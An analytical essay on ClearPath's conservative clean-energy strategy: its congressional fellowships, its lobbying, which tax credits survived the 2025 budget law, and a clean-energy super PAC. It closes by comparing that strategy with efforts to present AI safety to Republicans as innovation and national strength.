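An aide who has seen a fuel laboratory and questioned its engineers will probably write better questions for a hearing on nuclear fuel. The aides also worked for members of committees that matter to ClearPath: Science, Budget, Ways and Means, Natural Resources and Appropriations, according to Wetherbee and Houghtalen (2024), who work for ClearPath. But nearly everyone on the schedule worked for ClearPath, the laboratory or a company that wanted to build or fuel reactors. Nobody was there to argue that reactors cost too much,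 as some free-market conservatives do, or that subsidies work better alongside a carbon price, as Fischer and Newell found. The schedule mentions emissions only in its description of the bus briefing.

### A year in a Republican office

ClearPath started the Conservative Climate Leadership Program in March 2024. It hired Dana Faught, who had recruited college students for internships at The Fund for American Studies for more than 15 years, to run it. The program has three parts:

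- Congressional fellows work full-time for a year in a conservative House or Senate office.
- ClearPath fellows spend a year with the policy staff at its Washington office.
- Interns, mostly undergraduates, stay for a summer or a semester.

The congressional fellowships are older than the program. ClearPath advertises placements with the House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, which closed when Republicans took over the House in January 2023. It also advertises placements with the House science committee and the House and Senate Western Caucuses, groups of mostly western Republicans.

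Both ClearPath and the congressional office must approve a fellow. According to ClearPath's early guide for applicants, *Are you seeking career opportunities in clean energy policy?*, the organization makes a conditional offer and matches the fellow with an office based on the fellow's skills and interests and the office's needs. The office then holds a final interview. The process usually takes six to eight weeks, and ClearPath pays the fellow.

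The fellowship's requirements have varied. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists it as mid-career, while ClearPath also welcomed recent graduates in its early guide. ClearPath's job posting *Congressional Fellow* required a college degree, two to five years of closely related experience, and "a professional and personal commitment to ClearPath's mission and values," which include limited government and free markets.

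Much of a fellow's job is ordinary office work, such as answering letters from constituents, attending hearings, writing memos and tracking bills. ClearPath's *Host a Congressional Fellow*, addressed to congressional offices, compares a fellow to a Swiss Army knife who can take phone calls one minute and prepare background for a committee hearing the next. A fellow is attractive to a small office with a tight budget because the office gets an extra aide for a year without paying a salary.

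Through the fellowship, ClearPath also pays someone who helps a lawmaker follow the subjects it lobbies on. Congress allows such arrangements, and the Senate's list includes fellowships sponsored by Brookings, scientific societies and groups with political views. Still, a lawmaker may hear ClearPath's views from both a lobbyist and a fellow on its payroll.

The training covers energy and career skills. At an event in July 2025, young professionals held a mock congressional hearing and practiced making a good first impression, according to ClearPath Action's *The Rundown* (2025). That fall the fellows spent three days in Chicago, where they toured Argonne and attended sessions on confidence, creativity and leadership. White (2025), writing on ClearPath's website, mentions one exercise with Lego.

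When ClearPath's fellowship program started, five current and former fellows were working on Capitol Hill, and the group hoped to have 15 by the end of 2024 (Cama 2024, *Conservative clean energy group launches Congress fellowship program*). ClearPath invited more offices to host fellows in its reviews of 2024 and 2025 but didn't report how many fellows there had been. By comparison, the second class of a National Academies climate fellowship for congressional staff had 36 people (*Building a Fellowship That Empowers Policymakers to Leverage Science*). That program teaches people who already work in Congress, whereas ClearPath adds people to conservative offices.

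Some fellows stay in the field. Mallory Shaevsky, for example, joined ClearPath's government affairs team and now works with congressional staff on its behalf. ClearPath offers to help its best fellows find jobs with companies and other organizations in its network.

Between December 2024 and July 2025, ClearPath renamed the program the ClearPath Conservative Leadership Program, dropping the word "climate." In the older guide, ClearPath sought people "passionate about climate and clean energy policy." On the current page, *Leadership Program*, it promotes "markets over mandates" and criticizes "stifling regulation," but gives no reason for the new name. The change resembles Faison's shift in message in 2016. A job posting under the new name still asked for a strong understanding of climate science.

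### How ClearPath works with lawmakers

Testimony lets ClearPath give a committee several policy options at once. In February 2025, Jeremy Harrell told a Senate committee that slow permits were holding back new power plants, pipelines and transmission lines (*Testimony of Jeremy Harrell*, 2025). He opened with competition from China and Russia, and noted that most of the 200,000 jobs created by recent investment in clean manufacturing were in Republican districts. His suggestions included automatic approval for projects when an agency misses its deadline to decide, and limits on lawsuits against approved projects.

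Harrell also proposed "permit-by-rule," in which an agency would publish its conditions in advance and a company would get its permit by certifying that it met them, instead of waiting for the agency to review each project. An aide could turn an idea this specific into a bill fairly quickly. But committees choose their witnesses, so Harrell's invitation may only mean that some members already wanted to hear his ideas.

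Shelley Moore Capito, who chaired the hearing, already knew ClearPath. Faison had praised her work on the 45Q expansion in 2018. In 2024 she and her staff came to ClearPath to celebrate a new law on nuclear licensing, according to ClearPath Action's *The Rundown 2024* (2024). The newsletter regularly names the Republicans behind bills ClearPath Action favors, along with their Democratic partners. This gives lawmakers useful publicity at little cost to ClearPath.

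ClearPath also takes lawmakers on trips. In May 2022 it announced a tour of clean-energy projects in Houston for House conservatives. Seventeen members of Congress came to its tenth-anniversary celebration in March 2024, which is a sign of good access but not evidence that any of them changed their opinions.

The super PAC began with five candidates in 2016, and the ClearPath Action Fund now lists many more Republicans it has supported, including Fred Upton of Michigan and Ryan Costello of Pennsylvania. After leaving Congress, Costello endorsed the fellowship program and appeared at its first professional development event. Greg Walden, another former congressman who endorsed the program, was already on ClearPath's advisory board. Costello and Walden know how congressional offices work and may well be right that Republicans need more energy experts, but their endorsements are not independent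 because both men already had ties to ClearPath.

### The Conservative Climate Caucus

John Curtis, a Utah Republican now in the Senate, founded the Conservative Climate Caucus in the House in 2021. A caucus is an informal group of members who share an interest. It has no power over bills, and its members' aides usually do the work of running it.

ClearPath has offered to pay for some of that work. It advertised for a communications fellow to work in the office of a Republican member of the caucus. The fellow would help prepare caucus meetings, plan briefings and site visits, and write talking points, newsletters and opinion articles. The fellow would also do research for the caucus and reach out to conservative organizations. A person paid by a group that opposes emissions limits would therefore help shape how the caucus presented climate policy.

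According to the Milken Institute, Powell served on the board of the nonprofit Conservative Climate Foundation while he was running ClearPath. None of this means ClearPath controls the caucus. Curtis and his colleagues had their own political reasons for starting the caucus, and ClearPath may only be helping lawmakers who already shared its approach.

In April 2024 Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa succeeded Curtis as chair. She promised to promote "U.S. energy dominance" and a competitive economy while reducing emissions (ClearPath Action, *The Rundown*, 2024). A Republican can join such a group and publicly acknowledge climate change without promising to vote for a limit on emissions. That probably makes recruiting easier, but it also makes membership a poor measure of support for climate policy.

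### Has the training changed anyone's views?

Public records show who attended ClearPath's trips and whom it hired, but not whether an aide came home with a different opinion or whether a fellow's memo changed a lawmaker's vote.

In the testimonials ClearPath publishes, participants mostly describe gaining skills and contacts. One former fellow learned "how to network" and ask good questions. Clara Wheelock, a fellow with the Senate Western Caucus, said the Chicago trip had "reinforced my dedication to my current work," so by her account it strengthened a commitment she already had.

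The programs also have strong selection effects, meaning that differences in results come from who took part rather than what the program did. ClearPath looks for fellows who share its values and places them in offices that already support conservative clean-energy policy. Steiner and Faught (2024) wrote that a fellow would "align with conservative values" and care about climate and clean energy. If nine out of ten former fellows favor more money for reactors, perhaps nine out of ten already did when they applied. Conservative AI fellowships that choose people who are already worried about AI have the same problem.

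A fair test would compare fellows with similar people who did not get a place. Suppose ClearPath had 30 qualified applicants for 15 fellowships and chose among them by lottery. Three years later, researchers could count how many people in each group worked on energy policy. If 12 of the fellows and 10 of the others did, the program might have added only two people to the field, even though the fellows' results alone would make it look very successful.

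Even with a lottery, researchers would have trouble detecting an effect in a program this small. With 15 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 30 percentage points. Researchers could combine several years of fellows, or study the trips, which are shorter and cheaper to repeat. ClearPath could invite twice as many aides as it had seats, fill the seats by lottery, and question everyone before the trip and six months later. To study lawmakers, it could assign fellows by lottery among offices that wanted one, then compare the bills and votes of lawmakers who got a fellow with those of lawmakers who didn't.

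The programs could still be valuable without changing anyone's views. If a fellowship gets a young conservative who already cares about nuclear power into Congress a few years earlier, or keeps them from leaving for a better-paid job, Republicans have expertise for drafting reactor bills that they would otherwise have lacked. Nelson's career is a good example, though he might have reached the Senate without ClearPath.

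The choice of fellows also affects which policies they will use their expertise to support. A conservative who favors a carbon tax might know just as much about energy but would have trouble professing a personal commitment to ClearPath's values. The fellowships can therefore increase the number of Republicans working on clean energy without adding anyone likely to write an emissions limit. Researchers would have to ask both fellows and unsuccessful applicants for their views on emissions limits, as well as on reactors, to find out whether this happens.

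## 2021 to 2026: which clean-energy policies survived Republican control

Breakthrough Energy, the MacArthur Foundation and other funders of mainstream environmental groups have also given money to conservative climate groups. Collomb explains in *Clean Energy Conservatives and their Opponents* that they hoped support from both parties would make climate policies last. That hope faced a hard test in 2025, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. President Trump had campaigned on dismantling Biden's climate program, which he called the "Green New Scam."

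### Three laws from the Biden years

The Energy Act of 2020 had authorized programs without funding most of them. The infrastructure law that Biden signed in November 2021 supplied much of the missing money, including about $2.5 billion for demonstration reactors, and added $8 billion for regional hydrogen projects. Nineteen Republican senators voted for it, but only 13 House Republicans did.

No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The act created or changed 21 clean-energy tax provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) Wage and Apprenticeship Requirements* (2025). It raised the 45Q credit for carbon capture at factories and power plants to $85 per ton stored and $60 per ton used.

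The act also changed which power plants qualified for tax credits. The older credits covered only named technologies, such as wind and solar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026), the new ones were open to any plant that began operating in 2025 or later and emitted no greenhouse gases, including nuclear plants and plants using technologies not yet invented.

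A plant's owner chooses between two credits. One pays about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years, and the other covers 30 percent of the construction cost. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would earn about $237 million a year from the first credit, or $2.4 billion over the decade. If the reactor cost $10 billion to build, the construction credit would be worth $3 billion. Expensive plants therefore tend to do better with the construction credit.

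The third law, the ADVANCE Act of 2024, cost the government little and passed the Senate 88 to 2. It lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and directed the commission to work faster. This was the law that Senator Capito and her staff celebrated at ClearPath's office.

### What ClearPath asked for in 2024

Collomb's study of what four conservative groups published in 2024 covers the last months before Republicans regained power. He left out replies and reposts on X. Because Heritage Action works on many subjects, he searched its site for statements on climate and energy. He then sorted the material by hand into five themes.

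| Theme | ClearPath | Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions | Heritage Action and the American Energy Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulation | Mostly silent, but wanted faster permits | Opposed, and wanted faster permits | Opposed |
| Climate action | In favor | In favor | Not in favor |
| Federal investment in energy | In favor | In favor | Opposed |
| Energy mix | All sources, silent on a carbon tax | All sources, against a carbon tax | Fossil fuels and nuclear power, against wind, solar and a carbon tax |
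| Geopolitics | Invest at home to rely less on China and Russia | Invest at home to rely less on China and Russia | Also hostile to China, which the alliance said green subsidies helped |

ClearPath was more open about climate change than its slogans suggest. Collomb found that ClearPath and Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions wrote freely of "climate benefits" and "deep decarbonization," although other researchers had noticed that clean-energy conservatives often avoid the subject. The two groups also praised parts of the Inflation Reduction Act while Trump was promising to repeal it.

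But neither group showed any interest in what Collomb calls demand-side approaches, such as a carbon tax, which would make people use less fossil fuel. Both wanted more pipelines as well as more clean energy, and both criticized Biden's pause on new terminals for exporting natural gas, arguing that American fuel is cleaner than its foreign competitors'. ClearPath's Matthew Mailloux criticized Biden's environmental reviews, saying that delays in issuing permits had "ultimately increased emissions."

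All four groups were enthusiastic about nuclear power. Only ClearPath and its ally mentioned its climate benefits, while the other two praised it as a plentiful and reliable source of electricity. Nuclear power therefore had supporters who rejected climate policy when the repeal fight began.

### The budget law of July 2025

In the summer of 2024, eighteen House Republicans wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking him to keep the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy credits. Johnson suggested that the party might repeal parts of the act rather than all of it, which angered members who wanted full repeal. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, cut some credits deeply and left others almost unchanged.

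| Technology | Terms after July 2025 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | Construction had to begin before July 5, 2026, or the plant must produce power before 2028 | Cut sharply | Congressional Research Service |
| New nuclear plants | Full credit if construction begins before 2034, partial credit in 2034 and 2035 | Kept | Congressional Research Service |
| Geothermal power | Same dates as new nuclear plants | Kept | Congressional Research Service |
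| Energy storage | Same dates, construction credit only | Kept | Congressional Research Service |
| Hydrogen production | Construction must begin before 2028 | Shortened | White & Case |
| Existing nuclear plants | Same end date, new limits on foreign ties | Kept | Mondaq |
| Carbon dioxide stored underground (45Q) | Same rate, new limits on foreign ties | Kept | Mondaq |
| Carbon dioxide used, including for oil production (45Q) | Rate raised about 40 percent, to match storage | Increased | Congressional Research Service |

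The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) gave the start of 2033 as the deadline for a full nuclear or geothermal credit. In 2026, the Service's analysts instead gave the start of 2034, which is also how the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) read the law. White & Case's *New law changes IRA Tax Credits* describes the final terms for hydrogen. The table's entries on existing reactors and stored carbon dioxide rely on Mondaq's *Senate passes bill to scale back clean energy tax credits*, which summarizes the Senate text that the House then passed.

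A company that began building a solar farm in August 2026 had about 16 months to finish it and qualify for the tax credit, while a company planning a reactor can start construction as late as December 2033 and still receive the full credit under the 2022 law.

Congress's tax analysts expected the changes to the two main electricity credits to save about $152 billion from 2026 to 2033, and the more generous 45Q credit to cost an extra $10.9 billion. The $152 billion figure is rough. It includes more savings from restricting the construction credit than the same analysts had expected in 2023 from abolishing it.

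Congress kept the zero-emissions rule for the new electricity credits but exempted fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it. Fuel cells now qualify for the construction credit regardless of their emissions. Congress also let producers of metallurgical coal, the kind used to make steel, claim 2.5 percent of their costs under a credit it had created for parts such as solar panels and batteries.

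The new limits on foreign ties are aimed mainly at China. Companies under certain kinds of foreign control cannot claim the credits, and neither can a new power plant that depends too heavily on equipment from them. A battery project that buys too much from Chinese suppliers can lose the storage credit that Congress kept. The limits write national-strength framing into tax law, where it can slow clean energy as well as support it.

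### Why some credits survived

The policies that survived closely match ClearPath's priorities. In 2016 Faison chose nuclear power, hydropower and carbon capture, and left wind and solar to liberals. All three kept their tax credits in 2025, while wind and solar lost most of theirs. One would expect this pattern if innovation framing had protected ClearPath's technologies.

One would expect the same pattern if Faison had chosen technologies that Republicans already liked. Republican senators were asking for nuclear power in 2005, nine years before he founded ClearPath. Heritage Action supports nuclear power today, though it opposes federal investment in energy.

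Wind and solar are a better test, because they had conservative advocates who used the same language. Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions told Republicans that clean energy, specifically including wind and solar, was about "promoting innovation, economic growth and American leadership," but Congress still cut support for both. Advocates had used much the same framing for the technologies that kept their support, so the framing can't explain why Congress treated wind and solar differently. The framing may still have helped with technologies that Republicans had no strong feelings about, such as geothermal power.

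The oil industry's interest in carbon capture is a better explanation for 45Q. Congress left the payment for storage alone and raised the payment for use, which covers pumping carbon dioxide into old oil fields. An oil company that used a million tons a year from new capture equipment would now receive $85 million instead of $60 million. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists carbon capture among the bill's consistent winners, alongside biofuels, nuclear power, and oil and gas. These facts show who gains from the change but don't prove who obtained it. The oil industry's interest also does little to explain why reactors and batteries kept their credits.

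Local projects gave the clean-energy credits little protection. Harrell had told senators in February 2025 that most new clean-manufacturing jobs were in Republican districts, and some Republicans had asked Johnson to save the credits. But nearly all the Republicans who had written letters defending the wind and solar credits voted for the bill, according to Canary Media's *There’s a super PAC battling anti-clean energy forces in the U.S*.

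Moderate Republicans may have won smaller concessions. Late in the debate, senators considered a new tax on wind and solar projects, and Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that several moderates got it removed. The same negotiations gave hydrogen producers two more years. White & Case's *Amendments to IRA Tax Credits in the Senate Budget Bill* (2025) records that the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, so one more Republican vote against it would have defeated it. Each moderate could therefore have demanded more for wind and solar, but none used that leverage to save the credits.

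Data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other services, need a great deal of electricity. This gave Republicans a reason unrelated to climate to want more power plants. That demand suits nuclear and geothermal power, which run day and night. But supply was probably not Congress's main concern, since it started by cutting support for solar, which developers can build quickly. *Trump favors fossil fuels. Solar is booming on his watch*, an opinion column by Slavonic (2026), cites federal figures showing that solar makes up 51 percent of the large-scale generating capacity planned for 2026. Developers may be rushing to build some of that capacity to meet the deadlines in the budget law.

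Congress may also have cut the wind and solar credits because that saved more money. Wind and solar companies were building many projects and claiming large credits, whereas few companies would finish a new reactor before 2033. But Congress passed up other large savings. In 2023 its analysts had estimated that repealing the credit for existing reactors would save $24.9 billion by 2033, and that undoing the 2022 expansion of 45Q would save $27.6 billion.

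Party identity fits the results at least as well as any of these. Collomb calls Trump's hostility to wind power militant and says that groups such as Heritage Action benefit from presenting wind turbines and solar panels as technologies of the left. On July 7, three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to strictly enforce the end of the wind and solar credits, according to EY (2025). Van Boven had found in experiments that Republicans judge a climate policy partly by who proposes it. In 2025 they seem to have judged technologies similarly, and only some of those technologies were associated with Democrats.

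No single cause explains every outcome in the table. Oil money probably helped carbon capture, old loyalties probably helped nuclear power, and party hostility probably hurt wind and solar. ClearPath most plausibly made a marginal difference by explaining to friendly offices why geothermal power or storage should get the same dates as nuclear.

### Canceled awards

A tax credit is fairly safe once it is law, because a company that meets the conditions can claim it, while a grant depends more on the administration in office. In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright canceled 24 awards worth about $3.7 billion, most of them for carbon capture or cleaner factories. ClearPath had promoted these technologies for years, and the grants fit its argument that government should help industry innovate.

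The department also halted an experimental hydrogen project in Pennsylvania and a low-carbon cement project in California, according to Grist's *What a historic ‘blue wave’ midterm means for climate action*. Losing the cement project is particularly awkward for ClearPath's approach because making cement releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel, so the industry needs new technology even if it has clean power.

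The department has since returned to carbon capture, this time as part of modernizing coal plants. In June 2026 ClearPath Action told its subscribers of $350 million in federal money for four such projects, in Puerto Rico, Maryland, Alaska and West Virginia. Each includes carbon capture, and some of the money is for engineering studies. The projects could add or preserve about 3,565 megawatts of coal power.

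The awards may not reduce emissions. If a coal plant that would have closed stays open because of a grant and captures half its carbon dioxide, emissions go up unless it replaces a dirtier plant. ClearPath Action welcomed the awards as an "all-of-the-above approach" to reliability and competitiveness. The awards illustrate why Collomb asks whether such groups want to decarbonize the economy or only to enlarge the energy supply.

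### What got built

Laws and awards help the climate only if someone builds the equipment, and the early record on carbon capture is poor. In December 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed demonstrations that the Energy Department had funded since 2009. The department had spent about $684 million on eight projects at coal plants, and only one of them, Petra Nova, operated. It also spent $438 million on three industrial projects, two of which went into operation. Congress had funded all of this before Faison founded ClearPath, but the failures are a warning about the method he favors, because most of the coal projects collapsed for economic reasons that a grant did not remove.

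In November 2023, NuScale, an Oregon company, and a Utah-based group of local utilities canceled what was to be the country's first small modular reactor plant. The Energy Department had promised up to $1.4 billion for the plant, which was planned for Idaho. Early that year, the expected price of its power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even with the 2022 tax credits, and too few towns signed up to buy it. The regulator had certified a smaller version of the reactor that January but had not yet approved the more powerful version planned for Idaho. Still, the main problem was price, rather than the government obstruction that Powell had blamed for many of clean energy's difficulties.

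The most encouraging result came in 2026, when a new test reactor reached criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction keeps itself going. In a May 2025 executive order, Trump had set a goal of getting three test reactors to that point by July 4, 2026. By June 12, the Energy Department had announced that Mark-0, built by Antares Nuclear at Idaho National Laboratory, was the first to meet the deadline. ClearPath Action, which passed on the announcement, called Mark-0 the first new privately developed reactor to go critical at the laboratory in four decades. Several other companies were still trying.

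Mark-0 is a test reactor, and reaching criticality is little evidence of what its electricity would cost. Antares will use the tests to support a later application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Still, Congress had passed the nuclear law of 2018 to help private companies test reactors at government sites, and eight years later one company had done so. The pilot program and the deadline came from the administration, so it is hard to divide the credit between it and Congress.

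Geothermal power is growing more slowly. In the same newsletter, ClearPath Action celebrated a 25-megawatt expansion of The Geysers, a geothermal complex in California where an earlier federal award had helped test new techniques. Developers planned to add 43,400 megawatts of solar power in 2026. Solar, which Congress had just stopped subsidizing and ClearPath had never made a priority, was thus the largest source of new clean electricity.

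### Giving Green's case for ClearPath

Some climate donors saw the Republican victory as a reason to give ClearPath more. Giving Green, which researches climate charities for donors, announced a grant to ClearPath in April 2025. Giving Green's *ClearPath* (2025) argues that the organization's ties to conservative lawmakers would be "especially valuable under a Republican trifecta," meaning control of the White House and both chambers of Congress. Other groups were already turning to ClearPath for leadership, and without new money it might have had to reduce its work with them.

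The expected climate benefit is indirect. ClearPath helps protect federal research and demonstration programs, which make new technology cheaper, and other countries then adopt it. Giving Green credits ClearPath with helping to increase Energy Department funding every year since fiscal 2018. Giving Green did not include ClearPath among its top picks for donors, but it thought the ClearPath work it was funding was at least as effective as that of its top picks.

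In October 2025, after the budget law had passed, Giving Green announced another grant to ClearPath, this time for clean firm power. It listed among ClearPath's recent accomplishments explaining to members of Congress why they should preserve nuclear programs and energy tax incentives, and said this had "resulted in continued progress in advanced nuclear development." Giving Green did not estimate what would have happened without ClearPath. The claim is hard to accept in full because nuclear power's other supporters were numerous and powerful.

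The argument is stronger if it requires ClearPath to have made only a small difference. A donor in 2025 had few ways to influence a Republican Congress, and a large environmental group would have had trouble getting a meeting. If ClearPath raised the chance of keeping a $25 billion credit by one percentage point, that would be worth $250 million in expected support for nuclear power, many times its annual budget, but nobody has measured whether it did. Preserving a credit for existing reactors also prevents emissions only where they would otherwise have closed.

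### Making Republicans pay for their votes

In the fall of 2025, after the repeal, Peter Davidson and Brendan Bell of the investment firm Aligned Climate Capital started calling other solar investors to ask how they could hold the repeal's supporters accountable. Those calls led to the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC that shares its initials with the investment tax credit. Its chair is Tom Matzzie, who runs a clean-energy supplier and once worked for the liberal group MoveOn.

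Matzzie said on the podcast Volts that clean-energy companies usually try to tell a better story about their issue, but politicians care whether an industry is "safe or dangerous." He wanted members of Congress and their chiefs of staff to remember at the end of the year that attacking clean energy had cost people their seats. Most of the coalition's ads didn't mention energy and attacked candidates on whatever else might hurt them.

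Matzzie punished opponents of clean energy to show that opposing it wasn't safe. Faison took nearly the opposite approach in 2016, when he rewarded friends to show that supporting clean energy was safe, and promised positive ads and no attacks on other Republicans.

Like ClearPath, the coalition got most of its money from one person. Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, had given $6 million of the $6.78 million the coalition had raised by August 2026, according to *Climate Activist Money Meddles in GOP Primaries, Using MAGA Messaging* (O'Neil, 2026). *Meet The Super PAC Working To Crush Clean Energy's Political Foes* (Spector, 2026) reported that Larsen and other donors had promised $20 million for the year.

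Three Republican congressmen who had pushed to end the credits lost primaries after the coalition spent against them:

- Chip Roy, who was running for attorney general of Texas
- Andy Ogles, who was seeking reelection in Tennessee
- Ralph Norman, who was running for the Senate in South Carolina

Norman had helped start the Congressional Solar Caucus in 2018, according to The New Republic's *The Clean Energy Group Helping Pick Off Republicans* (2026). His later votes are further evidence that joining a friendly caucus commits a lawmaker to very little.

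The coalition's contribution to these defeats varies. It spent $1.7 million against Roy, whose opponent's campaign spent $24.7 million, according to E&E News' *Emboldened clean-energy donors eye big campaign spending*, and Roy said the donors had "zero impact." An effect is more likely in Ogles' race, where the coalition spent $2 million, more than both candidates combined, according to Cama's *What's next after solar PAC's win against Ogles?* (2026). Norman's opponent, Darline Graham, also had Trump's support, according to Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*.

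The coalition tried to avoid looking like an arm of the Democratic Party, and it spent against Dan McKee, the Democratic governor of Rhode Island. In *Clean energy super PAC looks to take down a Democratic governor*, Shemkus identified him as the coalition's first Democratic target. But nearly all of its targets in November were Republicans.

After the midterm elections, Matzzie claimed a large success, telling Holzman in *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* that the coalition was on track to win 12 or 13 of the 18 races it had entered. It had spent $2 million against Victoria Spartz of Indiana and $1.5 million against Lauren Boebert of Colorado, both of whom lost. Brant.One's *Solar PAC Targets GOP Lawmakers Over Clean Energy Policies* reports 19 favorable results in 23 races for $17 million, a count that may include primaries.

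Both numbers come from the coalition, and neither shows whether its spending changed any results. Democrats won the House and Senate, helped by anger over inflation and the war in Iran, so many Republicans in close races would have lost anyway. Steyer's 2014 results are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because Republicans did well that year and many of the Democrats he supported would have lost regardless of his spending. Boebert lost by only a few thousand votes, so advertising could have changed the result, but so could any other part of the campaign.

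The coalition's real aim is to change the votes of Republicans who kept their seats, and those Republicans have had little chance yet to show whether it worked. According to Grist, Democrats may try to restore some of the credits in the new Congress. If Republicans who voted for repeal in 2025 support restoring them, or ask for new concessions, Matzzie will have some evidence that fear works. Republicans might also conclude that the clean-energy industry is now their enemy, which would make ClearPath's work harder.

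### Innovate, build and sell

In January 2026, ClearPath set out its current agenda, which Epifani and White (2026) sum up as "let America innovate, build and sell." For innovation, they want research money and targeted investment in nuclear power, fusion, geothermal power and industrial materials. For building, they want faster permits, a stronger electric grid, and pipelines for natural gas and carbon dioxide. To sell American technology abroad, they want more help from federal finance agencies, and they praised Congress for renewing one of them, the Development Finance Corporation, in December 2025.

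Their opening argument is about data centers, factories, energy prices and foreign competition, with no mention of climate change. They call the goal of selling abroad "American energy dominance," a phrase Trump also favors. In June, ClearPath Action promoted the DOMINANCE Act, a House-passed bill to build energy and mineral supply chains with allies outside China's influence. Jeremy Harrell testified that month on six nuclear bills. One would drop a mandatory hearing held even when nobody objects to a license, a change ClearPath Action expected to save six months on average.

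The phrase "American energy dominance" is now so common that it no longer identifies a policy. In a statement quoted in The Blaze's *Green New Deal scammers fake being MAGA to defeat Chip Roy*, the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition said that energy dominance has to include solar, while threatening to end the careers of Republicans who disagreed.

Permitting reform is the item on ClearPath's agenda closest to becoming law. On November 19, 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to shorten environmental reviews and limit lawsuits against energy projects, two changes Harrell had asked for in his testimony the year before. Senator Capito, who had chaired that hearing, led the negotiations for Republicans. The House had not voted on the bill at the start of December, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026).

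The bill would help wind and solar farms and the power lines they need, along with gas plants and oil pipelines. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, but Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, voted against it, saying that more renewable power "doesn't tackle climate change if you simultaneously promote the burning of more fossil fuels" (Scripps News, *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs*). Republicans blocked votes on his amendments, including one to stop the administration from canceling clean-energy grants for political reasons. Trump urged Congress to pass the bill as a "BIG WIN for U.S. ENERGY INDEPENDENCE and DOMINANCE."

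## 2024 to 2026: presenting AI safety to conservatives as innovation and national strength

In late 2024, some people working on AI safety realized that a Republican government might be in charge when the most powerful AI systems yet arrived, and that hardly anyone in their field was conservative. AE Studio, a company that researches alignment (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), had surveyed alignment researchers and supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and through which many people came to AI safety. Fewer than 2 percent of respondents identified as conservative.

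### The pitch to Republican offices

AE Studio spent several months before the election talking to congressional aides, think tank researchers and people from the House task force on AI. It told them that keeping AI from disempowering humanity was conservative in the most basic sense, because it protected what earlier generations had built. Its innovation argument was that if alignment research makes AI systems more useful as well as safer, funding it is an investment in American technology and doesn't require anyone to slow down. Its national-strength argument was that an AI system outside human control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would.

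The company mainly asked for a research program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, run jointly by government and industry. It also wanted light regulation.

AE Studio reported that the meetings went better than it had expected. Its staff began by explaining how AI works, including how little researchers know about what happens inside a model. They also described weak security at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of American technology. Once the aides understood the danger, they proposed remedies themselves, such as more money for the federal AI Safety Institute and Pentagon planning for AI that could match human abilities. AE Studio concluded that the field needed more real conservatives to explain the problem, rather than people pretending to be conservative.

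Faison had stopped asking Republicans to agree about climate change, but AE Studio tried to convince them of the danger from AI before it discussed policy. Its method was closer to Goldberg's video experiment, in which trusted speakers told Republicans that warming was real. If the meetings did change minds, the new information or the messenger may have mattered more than the talk of innovation.

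The meetings are weak evidence. AE Studio was reporting on its own work, and it did not name the offices or say how many had turned it down. An office that agrees to a meeting is probably more open than one that refuses, and aides are usually polite to visitors. The company also does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund, and it acknowledged this conflict of interest.

Even if the report is accurate, an aide who suggests more research money is doing only what 47 Republican senators did in June 2005. A harder test would be to ask the same offices to support a law requiring companies to test their models before release, then compare the answers with those of similar offices AE Studio had not visited.

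Other AI governance researchers gave similar advice shortly after the election. They expected the new administration to care most about national security, followed by economic growth, and advised people running safety projects to look for common ground. They thought that a registry of advanced chips, identity checks on chip buyers and rewards for whistleblowers had a good chance, but that treaties devoted purely to AI safety did not. They also saw the Defense Department as a possible ally, partly because Republicans are less likely to cut its budget.

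These researchers wanted agreement with American interests to be only a moderate priority, but said new projects should not propose anything plainly against them. That is close to ClearPath's bargain. A group that follows this advice may get a hearing on chip smuggling, but it gives up asking for a treaty or a pause, even if the danger turns out to be worse than it thought. The researchers expected that some events could quickly change what was politically possible. After such an event, a group that had spent years recruiting opponents of limits would have few people who could write them.

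### How far the comparison with energy holds

ClearPath can promote reactors without attacking coal because reactors can win customers from coal plants. AI innovation, taken literally, means building more of the technology that creates the risk. A more capable AI system does not replace a dangerous one the way a reactor can replace a coal plant. A hospital may switch to the more capable system, but a criminal can keep using the old one, and the new one may itself be more dangerous.

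The closer equivalents of clean energy are alignment research, evaluation (testing a model for dangerous abilities and behavior) and laboratory security (protecting a company's models and research from theft). A lawmaker can support all three as American technology without voting to restrict anyone.

But much of this work is more like carbon capture than a reactor, because it has drawbacks that customers may not want to accept. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, time or money a developer loses by making a system safer.

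Suppose a company can choose between two safety methods. The first makes its coding assistant follow instructions more reliably, so customers pay more for the assistant and the company adopts the method voluntarily. The second makes the assistant 20 percent slower and prevents a rare but disastrous failure. A company that adopts the second method loses customers to rivals that don't. Federal research money could help develop both methods, but the second would probably spread only if the law required it or if companies had to pay for the damage their systems caused.

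AE Studio was counting on safety methods with a negative alignment tax, meaning methods that also make AI more capable. It conceded that its ideas were much more plausible if researchers found such methods, and it expected the new government to reject safety measures that made AI noticeably less capable.

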